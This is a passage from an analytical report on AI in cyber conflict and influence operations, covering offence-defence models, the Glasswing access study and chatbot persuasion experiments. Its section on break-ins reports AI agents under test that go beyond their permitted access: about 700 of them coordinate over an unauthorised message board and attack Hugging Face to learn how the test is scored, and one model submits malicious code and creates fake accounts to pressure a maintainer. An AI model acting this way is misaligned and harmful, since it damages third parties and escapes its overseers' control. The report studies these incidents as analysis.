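Weaker actors seem to have gained more relative to what they could do before. A lone activist would have struggled to attack 42 organisations, and would have needed to understand many different systems. A Russian intelligence service already had people for such work.

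Anthropic goes further and argues that AI has given criminals and states the same advanced capabilities, so that intent is now the main difference between them. Its own cases don't quite support this. The activist mostly targeted political organisations, which are seldom well defended. The Russian operator broke into suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, and had malware for both phones and computers. A state can also do more with what it steals. For example, plans for a drone's vision system are worth far more to an army at war than to a gang that has to find a buyer.

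Skilled states can also use AI without a company monitoring them. In November 2026 Britain's NCSC reported that Russian hackers were adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. No company can cut off a model that runs on the hackers' own computers, as Anthropic can by banning an account. The NCSC had said in 2025 that only highly capable states would be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations, because this takes money, expertise and good training data. Retraining an existing model costs much less than building one, so more states may be able to afford it.

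The NCSC has not published the models or the operations, so outsiders cannot tell how much the retraining helped. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible.

Western states use these models too. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help it use a Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, according to Global Times' *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*. It was unclear whether the engineers were helping with live operations. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and used the story to accuse Britain of hypocrisy, but the story still illustrates a gap in company reports on misuse. These reports cover customers the company has banned, so they leave out operations by the company's own government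 and by attackers careful enough to use an open model. They therefore probably overstate how much of the problem comes from weak and careless attackers.

### Break-ins with no hostile operator

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

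On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

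A mistaken belief that a target is simulated does not fully explain why AI models attack real ones. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often.

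These were real intrusions, but a normal threat assessment does not account for them. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals. That may well be right, but it assumes that an attack starts with a hostile actor. OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face, so an assessor who put intent first, as British doctrine does, would have found no threat.

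Analysts judge a government's intent from its interests, statements and past behaviour, which usually change slowly. The agents arguably had an intent of their own, since they were trying to learn about the scoring, but an agent's aim can come from its current task. Sanctions and threats of retaliation, which might deter a government, don't work against an agent.

It makes more sense to assess such incidents as accidents, based on how often they could happen and how much damage they could do. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents a week and one in 50,000 gets out of its test environment and into someone else's network. That makes two intrusions a week, even if the company has no hostile intent. Better isolation and fewer tests with internet access would reduce that number.

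The victim of an accidental intrusion may not know that it was an accident. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese telecoms company, Chinese analysts would see a skilled intrusion from the computers of a firm that reportedly helps the NSA with offensive operations. The firm could explain that the model had escaped from a test, but the analysts would have little reason to believe it.

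## Project Glasswing: whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Any of GTG-1002's targets could have used a similar model to search its own network for weaknesses before the hackers did, so the comparison has to include what defenders gain from AI. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) analyzes what should happen if both sides get better at finding flaws at the same time.

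### When both sides search harder

Their model starts with software that contains N flaws. The attacker spends effort A on looking for them and the defender spends effort D, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. The expected number of zero-days is:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't be more than N. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

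| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 80 | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

More searching favours the attacker at first and the defender later. At low effort, the two sides have mostly found different flaws, so further searching gives the attacker more to use. Once effort passes 50, the defender has found so many flaws that most of the attacker's discoveries are useless.

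Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in land war. A wall along half a border does little good, because the invader goes around it. Partly because of the cost, France had not extended its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, and in 1940 Germany attacked through Belgium. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might have done better.

The pattern complicates the offence-defence balance, which Glaser and Kaufmann define as the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's. If the defender puts in 50 units of effort, the attacker needs only 2 to expect one zero-day, a ratio of 0.04. If the defender puts in 99, the attacker needs 100, and the ratio is about 1. The balance therefore depends on how much effort the two sides put in as well as on the technology.

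In this model, the defender wins only by finding nearly every vulnerability. With an effort of 95 on each side, the attacker can still expect to have almost five zero-days. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero-days.

Some kinds of defence may never reach that point. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a missile and a ship fires two at each missile, 4 per cent of the missiles get through. Ten missiles produce 0.4 hits on average, and 100 missiles produce four, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fire enough interceptors to stop every missile, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

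### Shared discoveries, new code and missing patches

The formula assumes that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other finds. The best study available in 2019 was inconclusive, but it suggested that attackers seldom rediscovered flaws that defenders had found. Two sides that use the same AI model are more likely to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If both sides spend 50, and the defender already knows 40 of the attacker's 50 flaws instead of 25, the attacker has 10 zero-days instead of 25.

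Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Real programs keep changing, and AI helps people write more code. If programmers add ten flaws a month and the defender finds half of the existing ones each month, the number left after each search settles at ten rather than zero. A defender who finds 90 per cent each month would get it down to about one.

Finally, the formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, even if customers never install the patch. The next table extends the model to include such customers and shows how many flaws the attacker can use against three organisations that run the same software.

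| Effort on each side | Installs every patch | Installs half | Installs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 80 | 16 | 48 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

An organisation that installs every patch is eventually safe, but one that installs only half becomes steadily less safe as attackers and defenders improve, because attackers find more flaws and half the fixes never reach its computers.

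### Why attackers might gain more

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call organisations that neglect security "trailing-edge". They cite UK government figures showing that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. The 32 per cent figure may exaggerate the problem, because a small firm with no written policy may have computers that update automatically.

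Many of these firms have escaped attack because there were far more of them than there were skilled hackers. Suppose an attack takes £5,000 of labour and has a one in ten chance of earning £20,000. The expected return is £2,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to £500, the attack becomes worthwhile even though the firm's defences are no worse. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a model's full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65 in the NCSC's tests, though no public model had completed the attack by March 2026.

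Equifax, an American credit agency, shows how a company can know about a flaw and still fail to fix it. In March 2017 it received a warning about a critical flaw in software it used. Staff finished patching within days but missed one old web application. Hackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice until the end of July. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate list of the company's systems.

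AI now makes it much faster to turn a published software fix into an attack. Murphy and Stone report that one of them used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, to exploit several serious flaws within hours. The model had only the public descriptions of the flaws and the record of changes to each program's code.

AI could help such organisations too, for example by finding forgotten servers like the one at Equifax. Murphy and Stone expect the benefit to come slowly, because each company has a different mix of old systems and many can't hire enough security staff. Getting suppliers to write patches faster wouldn't help these organisations much. Google's researchers say that suppliers already meet the publication deadline, usually 90 days, for about 97 per cent of the zero-days the researchers report to them.

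*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes disadvantages that affect even well-run organisations. The best models are expensive to run for long periods, and a defender has to protect everything while an attacker can choose one part. If a thorough search for vulnerabilities costs $10,000 per program, a ministry with 1,000 programs needs $10 million, but its attacker needs only $10,000. This argument is weaker for widely used software, because the maker can search once for all its customers.

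Automating whole attacks could matter most in war. Cyberattacks played a fairly small part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which CNAS attributes to the fact that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work. AI could make cyberattacks fast enough to keep pace with an invasion, which would leave officials less time to calm a crisis.

CNAS also expects unreliable AI to harm defenders more than attackers. If a hospital's defensive agent shuts down patient records by mistake, it causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent. A criminal whose agent crashes one target can try another. Spies have more to lose from mistakes because they want to stay hidden, and the NCSC found that attacks by the models of early 2026 were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

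Even so, CNAS thinks that AI had helped defenders more up to 2025, and calls its future effect "not predetermined".

### Why defenders might gain more

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, told its annual conference in April 2026 that AI could be "a net positive for cyber defence", according to ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*. His conditions included defenders adopting AI and securing it. In an article that month, he accepted that AI would make flaws easier and cheaper to exploit. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that he thought the longer-term effect could still be positive if technology suppliers used AI tools themselves.

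Software suppliers have advantages that most attackers lack. Microsoft has the source code of Windows, can search it for flaws before release and can write a single fix that works for every customer, while an outsider has to start from the finished product.

Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Claude Mythos Preview, after finding 22 in version 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

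In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, Holley was suggesting that Mozilla could find nearly all of Firefox's flaws. But nobody knows how many flaws Firefox has. If the total is 300, Mozilla has few left to find. If it is 3,000, Mozilla has found less than a tenth, and an attacker with a similar model could find many of the others. The jump from 22 to 271 also shows how many flaws an earlier search can miss, although Mozilla searched different versions of Firefox and may not have put the same effort into both searches.

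In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the developers patched it before anyone could exploit it.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine common arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, then considers how AI might change each one. Some of these arguments seem to conflict, such as the claims that attackers need only one success and that they have to penetrate every defence. Both can be true, because one flaw may be enough to get into a network but not to reach its most valuable data.

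Lohn concludes that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer, and that AI will help attackers in some respects and defenders in others. People also measure the balance between them differently, such as by money spent or damage done, and cost estimates for attacks differ by a factor of a million. Lohn therefore asks how AI will change the current balance, and calls the answers preliminary.

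### Who could use Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing made it possible to test some of these arguments, because Anthropic gave some defenders a powerful model before others could get it. In April 2026 the company named 12 launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model to defend their own software and open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

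Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million for open-source security groups. IBM announced in May that it had joined. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

Firms under Chinese or Russian control could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Most independent researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws, had no access either.

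*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses these restrictions to estimate the effect of access to the model. It draws on public records of about 177,000 vulnerabilities to compare 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms in the six months before and after the launch.

Mosk compares growth rates because the Glasswing firms are much larger. Suppose a Glasswing firm goes from 30 published flaws a month to 90, while a Chinese firm goes from 10 to 15. The Glasswing firm's count has been multiplied by 3 and the Chinese firm's by 1.5, so the Glasswing firm's growth factor is twice as large. Mosk attributes such a difference to the model, assuming the two groups' counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

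### More than twice as many disclosures

By this measure, access to Mythos Preview raised the number of flaws firms disclosed by about 120 per cent. The average Glasswing firm had disclosed 29 flaws a month, so this meant about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their previous level, so the increase was not limited to trivial flaws.

Mosk's other comparisons suggest a smaller effect. Chinese firms lacked Anthropic's public models as well as Mythos Preview. When Mosk allowed separately for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63 per cent. The Glasswing firms' increase relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms was only about 40 per cent, and the statistical evidence was weaker. That comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June, so it could miss a later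 effect.

Information about who found the flaws also suggests that the increase may have had other causes. The firms' own teams found about 4 flaws a month per firm before they had access to the model and 32 afterwards, which strongly suggests that it helped. But reports from outside the affected firm also rose, from 18 to 54 a month. Some of these came from people who may have had access through Anthropic or another partner, but most independent researchers did not have access, so better public models or greater interest in security probably contributed.

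Some independent researchers shifted from Glasswing firms' software to other companies' software. Compared with researchers who had not worked on Glasswing firms' software, those who had worked only on it reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software. The numbers are small, roughly one fewer Glasswing flaw every two years for a researcher who mainly worked on that software. Still, some of the benefit may have reached companies that did not have the model.

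The extra discoveries did not noticeably slow repairs. Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported through one large disclosure programme about as fast as before, or faster. But Mosk could measure repair times only for flaws that the firms had disclosed. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws within a month, most of them still secret. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take about 21 months. For now, firms may be finding flaws faster than they can fix them.

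### Why a smaller share of flaws led to attacks

Mosk found no evidence that doubling the number of disclosures led to many more attacks, even though disclosing a flaw tells attackers about it. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms.

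The falling share sounds like a defensive success, but a larger number of disclosures can produce it without preventing any attacks. Suppose the firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them. If disclosures rise and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls as follows:

| Growth in disclosures | Flaws disclosed | Exploited within a month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
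| 2.2 times | 2,200 | 14 | 0.64% |
| 3.1 times | 3,100 | 14 | 0.45% |

Mosk's estimates imply that the real share fell to about 0.5 per cent. The 120 per cent increase, a factor of 2.2, gives every firm's growth equal weight and accounts for more than four-fifths of the fall. Another of Mosk's estimates, a factor of 3.1, gives more weight to firms with many flaws and accounts for the whole fall. The factor of 3.1 is probably the better match, because Mosk calculated the share from individual flaws, most of which belong to the largest firms.

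Mosk also attributes the falling share to dilution. Attackers were not using most of the additional flaws. Finding them may have prevented later attacks, but the number of zero-days attackers used did not fall detectably. Attackers had developed most of those zero-days before the launch, so a benefit could take longer to appear.

"Did not change detectably" is also consistent with a wide range of outcomes. For flaws exploited within three months, Mosk's best estimate is a fall of about a third, with a 95 per cent range from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40 per cent. For flaws exploited within one month, the range includes a doubling.

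Attackers had enough flaws to work with, since the number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and concentrate on the most rewarding flaws. Murphy and Stone expect AI to increase that capacity. Attackers had no access to Mythos Preview during the study, so the results describe a period when defenders had the better tool.

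### What the study could not observe

The study's most important limitation is that Mosk could see when a company published a fix but not when its customers installed it. An organisation that updates automatically benefits from every extra patch. One that is slow to install patches, as Equifax was in 2017, falls further behind and leaves attackers more flaws to try. Mosk's figures could therefore look the same whether most customers had become safer or many had become more exposed.

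The records of exploitation are also incomplete, because they include only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Small organisations with no security staff are among the least likely to do either.

Chinese products are also hard to compare with those of Glasswing firms. Most exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, and the first evidence of an attack typically appears 175 days after a flaw is published, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. In the main comparison, only eight flaws in Chinese products had known attacks within three months, against 59 for the Glasswing firms. Because there are so few cases and only 13 Glasswing firms, Mosk treats the fall in the share as suggestive.

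### AI attackers against AI defenders

A contest between agents avoids some of these problems because both sides use the same model. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform. The two teams in each match received identical vulnerable machines. One agent on each team defended its own machine while another attacked the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

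The defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3 per cent of attempts, and the attackers gained access in 28.3 per cent. But a patch is of little use if it breaks the service. Defenders patched a flaw and kept everything running in only 23.9 per cent of attempts, and in 15.2 per cent they did both and also kept the attacker out. Neither of these stricter results differed significantly from the attackers' success rate.

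This is weak evidence that the two sides were equal. There were 46 attempts at each job, so the lowest defensive figure represents seven successes and the attackers' figure represents 13. That gap could be real or due to chance. The result also depends on how success is defined. Attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, but some of those attacks failed without any help from the defender, so not all of them are clearly successes for defence.

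The defenders also started with an advantage, because they had full control of their own machine while the attackers had only its address. And Claude Sonnet 4 was much weaker than Mythos Preview, so the success rates are out of date.

The finding about broken services may remain true for longer. Of the 25 defenders that patched something, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. This supports CNAS's argument that reliability matters more to defenders than to attackers, because defenders can't let an agent change a hospital's or bank's systems until they trust it not to break them.

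### Racing to install a patch

Slow patching does more harm when attackers work quickly. Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in software that runs many websites, and the software's developers release a patch before anyone exploits the flaw. Attackers then use their own model to study the patch and have a working exploit five days later.

A business that takes two weeks to install the patch is exposed for nine days. Murphy and Stone cite UK figures in which about two-thirds of businesses had no policy of installing updates within two weeks.

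If AI cut the attackers' time from five days to one, the same business would be exposed for 13 days. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the flaw would still count in the defenders' favour because they found it first.

Website owners could limit access to their sites until they had installed the patch. That would make an attack harder, but it would also restrict legitimate users, which a count of successful attacks doesn't measure.

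### Unequal access between states

Governments can influence which defenders get the best tools. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

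Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to leading models is becoming part of national defence. They say a state without access resembles one of Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives an idea of how much access could matter. Suppose two rival states each depend on software with 100 flaws. One has a leading model and finds 80 flaws in its own software and 80 in its rival's. The other finds only 20 in its own and 20 in its rival's.

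The stronger state then expects to have 64 zero-days against its rival, while the rival expects to have only four against it. If both had the leading model, each would expect to have 16. The weaker state would be much safer, but the stronger one would face four times as many zero-days. The stronger state therefore has a security reason to keep the model to itself, even if its stated aim is defence.

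States share much of their software. A French ministry that uses Windows gets Microsoft's patches whether or not France has access to Mythos. Unequal access matters more for programs that a state maintains itself, such as a tax system, and for products from countries excluded from access. Chinese routers and cameras are used far beyond China, and hackers infect them in large numbers to build networks for further attacks. Denying the manufacturers the best tools could therefore leave other countries less safe too.

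Excluded states can use other models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is open-weight, so a government could keep running a downloaded copy even if the United States or China imposed new restrictions. But Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in official tests in July 2026, and China could stop its companies from releasing later versions.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. European countries built their own system, Galileo, because the United States, though an ally, could deny them GPS in a crisis. Training a leading AI model is beyond most countries' means, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, share resources with their neighbours and keep open models in reserve. They also recommend continued spending on basic security, since most successful intrusions still exploit failings such as unpatched systems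 and default passwords.

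## DCWeekly and other influence operations: what cheap text and persuasive chatbots change

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort by a state or its agents to shape opinion in a target population. Unlike a network intrusion, which can succeed unnoticed, it works only if people notice the material and believe it. Language models have made that material much cheaper to write. How much this helps propagandists depends on whether writing was what limited their operations.

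### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company financed by the oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran the best-known influence operation before language models. Its staff posed as Americans on social media. According to a 2018 US indictment, more than 80 employees were working on the American campaign by July 2016, and by September the wider project, which also covered other countries, had a monthly budget of over $1.25 million. Facebook later found about 80,000 of the agency's posts and estimated that they might have reached 126 million people.

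If each post had 100 words, the agency wrote 8 million words for Facebook. A language model could now produce that much for a few hundred dollars, but the saving matters only if the posts influenced readers.

Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users during the campaign and checked how many of the agency's posts they could have seen. Exposure had no measurable relationship with changes in attitudes or how people voted. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most, so the posts mainly reached people who already leaned the way the agency wanted. In the last month of the campaign, the average user saw about four posts a day from Russian accounts and 106 from national news media.

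The study covers only Twitter, and a survey of that size could miss a small effect. It also leaves out the Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked, which the American press covered heavily. Still, it suggests that the agency could have posted far more without changing many votes.

### How DCWeekly started using a language model

Disinformation websites were quickly adopting generative models by 2023. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) cites an estimate that synthetic articles increased by 474 per cent on these websites between January 2022 and May 2023, compared with 57 per cent on mainstream websites.

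DCWeekly, one of these sites, claimed to be an American news outlet, but its journalists were invented. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Most of its articles were ordinary news taken from elsewhere, which made the site look real. The operators mixed in more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

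Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the site in *Generative propaganda* to measure what a language model adds to a real operation. They had downloaded nearly every post before the site was exposed, and they analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

They could date the switch to 20 September. Before then, every article was copied almost word for word from a small group of sites, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched an article that another outlet had published the same day. One of the first new articles also carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

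Other articles accidentally included parts of the operators' instructions, such as to favour Republicans or be cynical about NATO. The model also scored possible source articles, and the operators presumably used these scores to decide what to publish. For example, it gave 75 to a Fox News report about alleged abuses by the US tax authority.

### More articles on more subjects

After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared the new output with a busier period earlier in the year, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and including those months would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operators also hired staff or changed their plans in September.

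Before it used a model, DCWeekly copied and pasted articles, which takes less work than any kind of writing, so the model can't have saved it much labour on each one. More likely, the model gave it more to publish. The site could already copy articles from The Gateway Pundit, which had the slant the operators wanted. With a model, it could also use mainstream American reports, which needed a new tone, and Russian ones, which needed translating.

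Wack and colleagues also measured how mixed the subjects were, using a statistical method that sorts the words of each article into 28 topics. The average score for topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55 per cent, though they describe it as almost double. The score measures the mix of topics within each article, so a site with one article purely about football and another purely about tax would score zero. The wider choice of sources is therefore better evidence than the score that the site became broader.

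Guns, crime and international news became more prominent topics after the switch. Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks later, which explains some of the change, but coverage of guns and crime still increased after the researchers accounted for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Readers rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods increased agreement. The older ones increased it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

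That fits an earlier experiment with GPT-3. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 24.4 per cent of people who had read no article agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. Even an early model could therefore nearly match human propagandists, at least with readers who had agreed to read the article.

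### Was text ever the bottleneck?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. The internet already held far more false stories than anyone could read, and people who wanted them could easily find them. Making more would do little, because people have to notice and trust a story before it can change their minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models have since become good at persuasion, but still thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

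Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps propagandists with volume and translation but not with distribution, their main challenge. A Russian operation called Stop News, for example, had an AI newsreader for its videos, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the operation's main X account had 172 followers and that none of the account's posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views.

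The opposing argument is that models can talk to each person individually, which propagandists could rarely do. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) was an early statement of this concern. If the Internet Research Agency's 80 employees had each held ten long daily conversations, they would have reached 800 people a day. A language model can hold 800 conversations at once and, unlike an article, can answer each person's objections.

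*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study led by Kobi Hackenburg, tested how much more persuasive a conversation with a chatbot is than a single message it has written. More than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which moved their opinions by about 10 points on average on a scale of 0 to 100. Conversation was more persuasive than a single message by 2.9 points (41 per cent) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52 per cent) for GPT-4.5.

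These figures imply that a single message moved opinion by about 7 points, so most of the effect did not depend on conversation. Tailoring the arguments to a person's background and attitudes added little, and less than conversation did. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction was much more persuasive than one generic message. The most effective approach in Hackenburg's study was to give people a lot of facts.

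### Chatbots against champion debaters

The next experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did paid research in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

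| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but made no statistically significant difference.

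Speed explained more of the models' advantage. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made a model write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends on the number of factual claims. The unlimited models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the limited one about 12. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited model, and the paper's figures imply that they made only about five. Whether the claims were true made little difference, because people mostly could not tell.

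Propagandists could therefore already argue well over text if they could find and pay enough skilled debaters. The models make that level of skill cheap and add more information than a person can type.

AI also had an advantage in raising money. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21p.

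Most of these effects had faded five to ten months later. The models' effect on political opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### An audience that chooses to talk

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the median political conversation lasted 14 minutes. A foreign propagandist has to find people willing to have such conversations without payment. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, calls this "a high bar to clear" in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

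Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested chatbot persuasion on people who had not agreed to a debate. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A comparison group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

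Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The result doesn't show that people see through covert persuasion. Few people spend much time discussing one economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert group probably heard far less argument than people whose whole conversation was about it. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade. But a real operation would have the same difficulty getting people onto its subject. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

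Suppose, hypothetically, that a state's agents message a million voters and one in 1,000 agrees to a full conversation. If 21 per cent of those 1,000 people change their answer, the operation has changed 210 answers. If about 15 per cent of the effect survives the next few months, as in Hackenburg's follow-up, about 30 of those changes remain. Getting two people in 1,000 to talk, instead of one, would help as much as doubling the model's persuasiveness.

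Costs follow the same pattern. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The model makes the conversation itself almost free, but the estimate includes the price of reaching people, so the total falls by only a quarter to a half.

In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. That advantage may not fully carry over to real campaigns, because a chatbot needs people to engage with it, while an advertisement can interrupt someone who has no wish to see it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found in experiments that people in both the US and Britain considered political outreach less acceptable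 when it was meant to persuade them, and that people in Britain were also less willing to take part.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes too far in concluding that the persuasion in these studies does not carry over to the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations already use AI for two-way conversations with the public, and nobody has measured how well this works. A government that controlled a popular chatbot would also already have an audience. A shift of one percentage point among 10 million users would be 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election if the effect lasted until the vote.

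### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026

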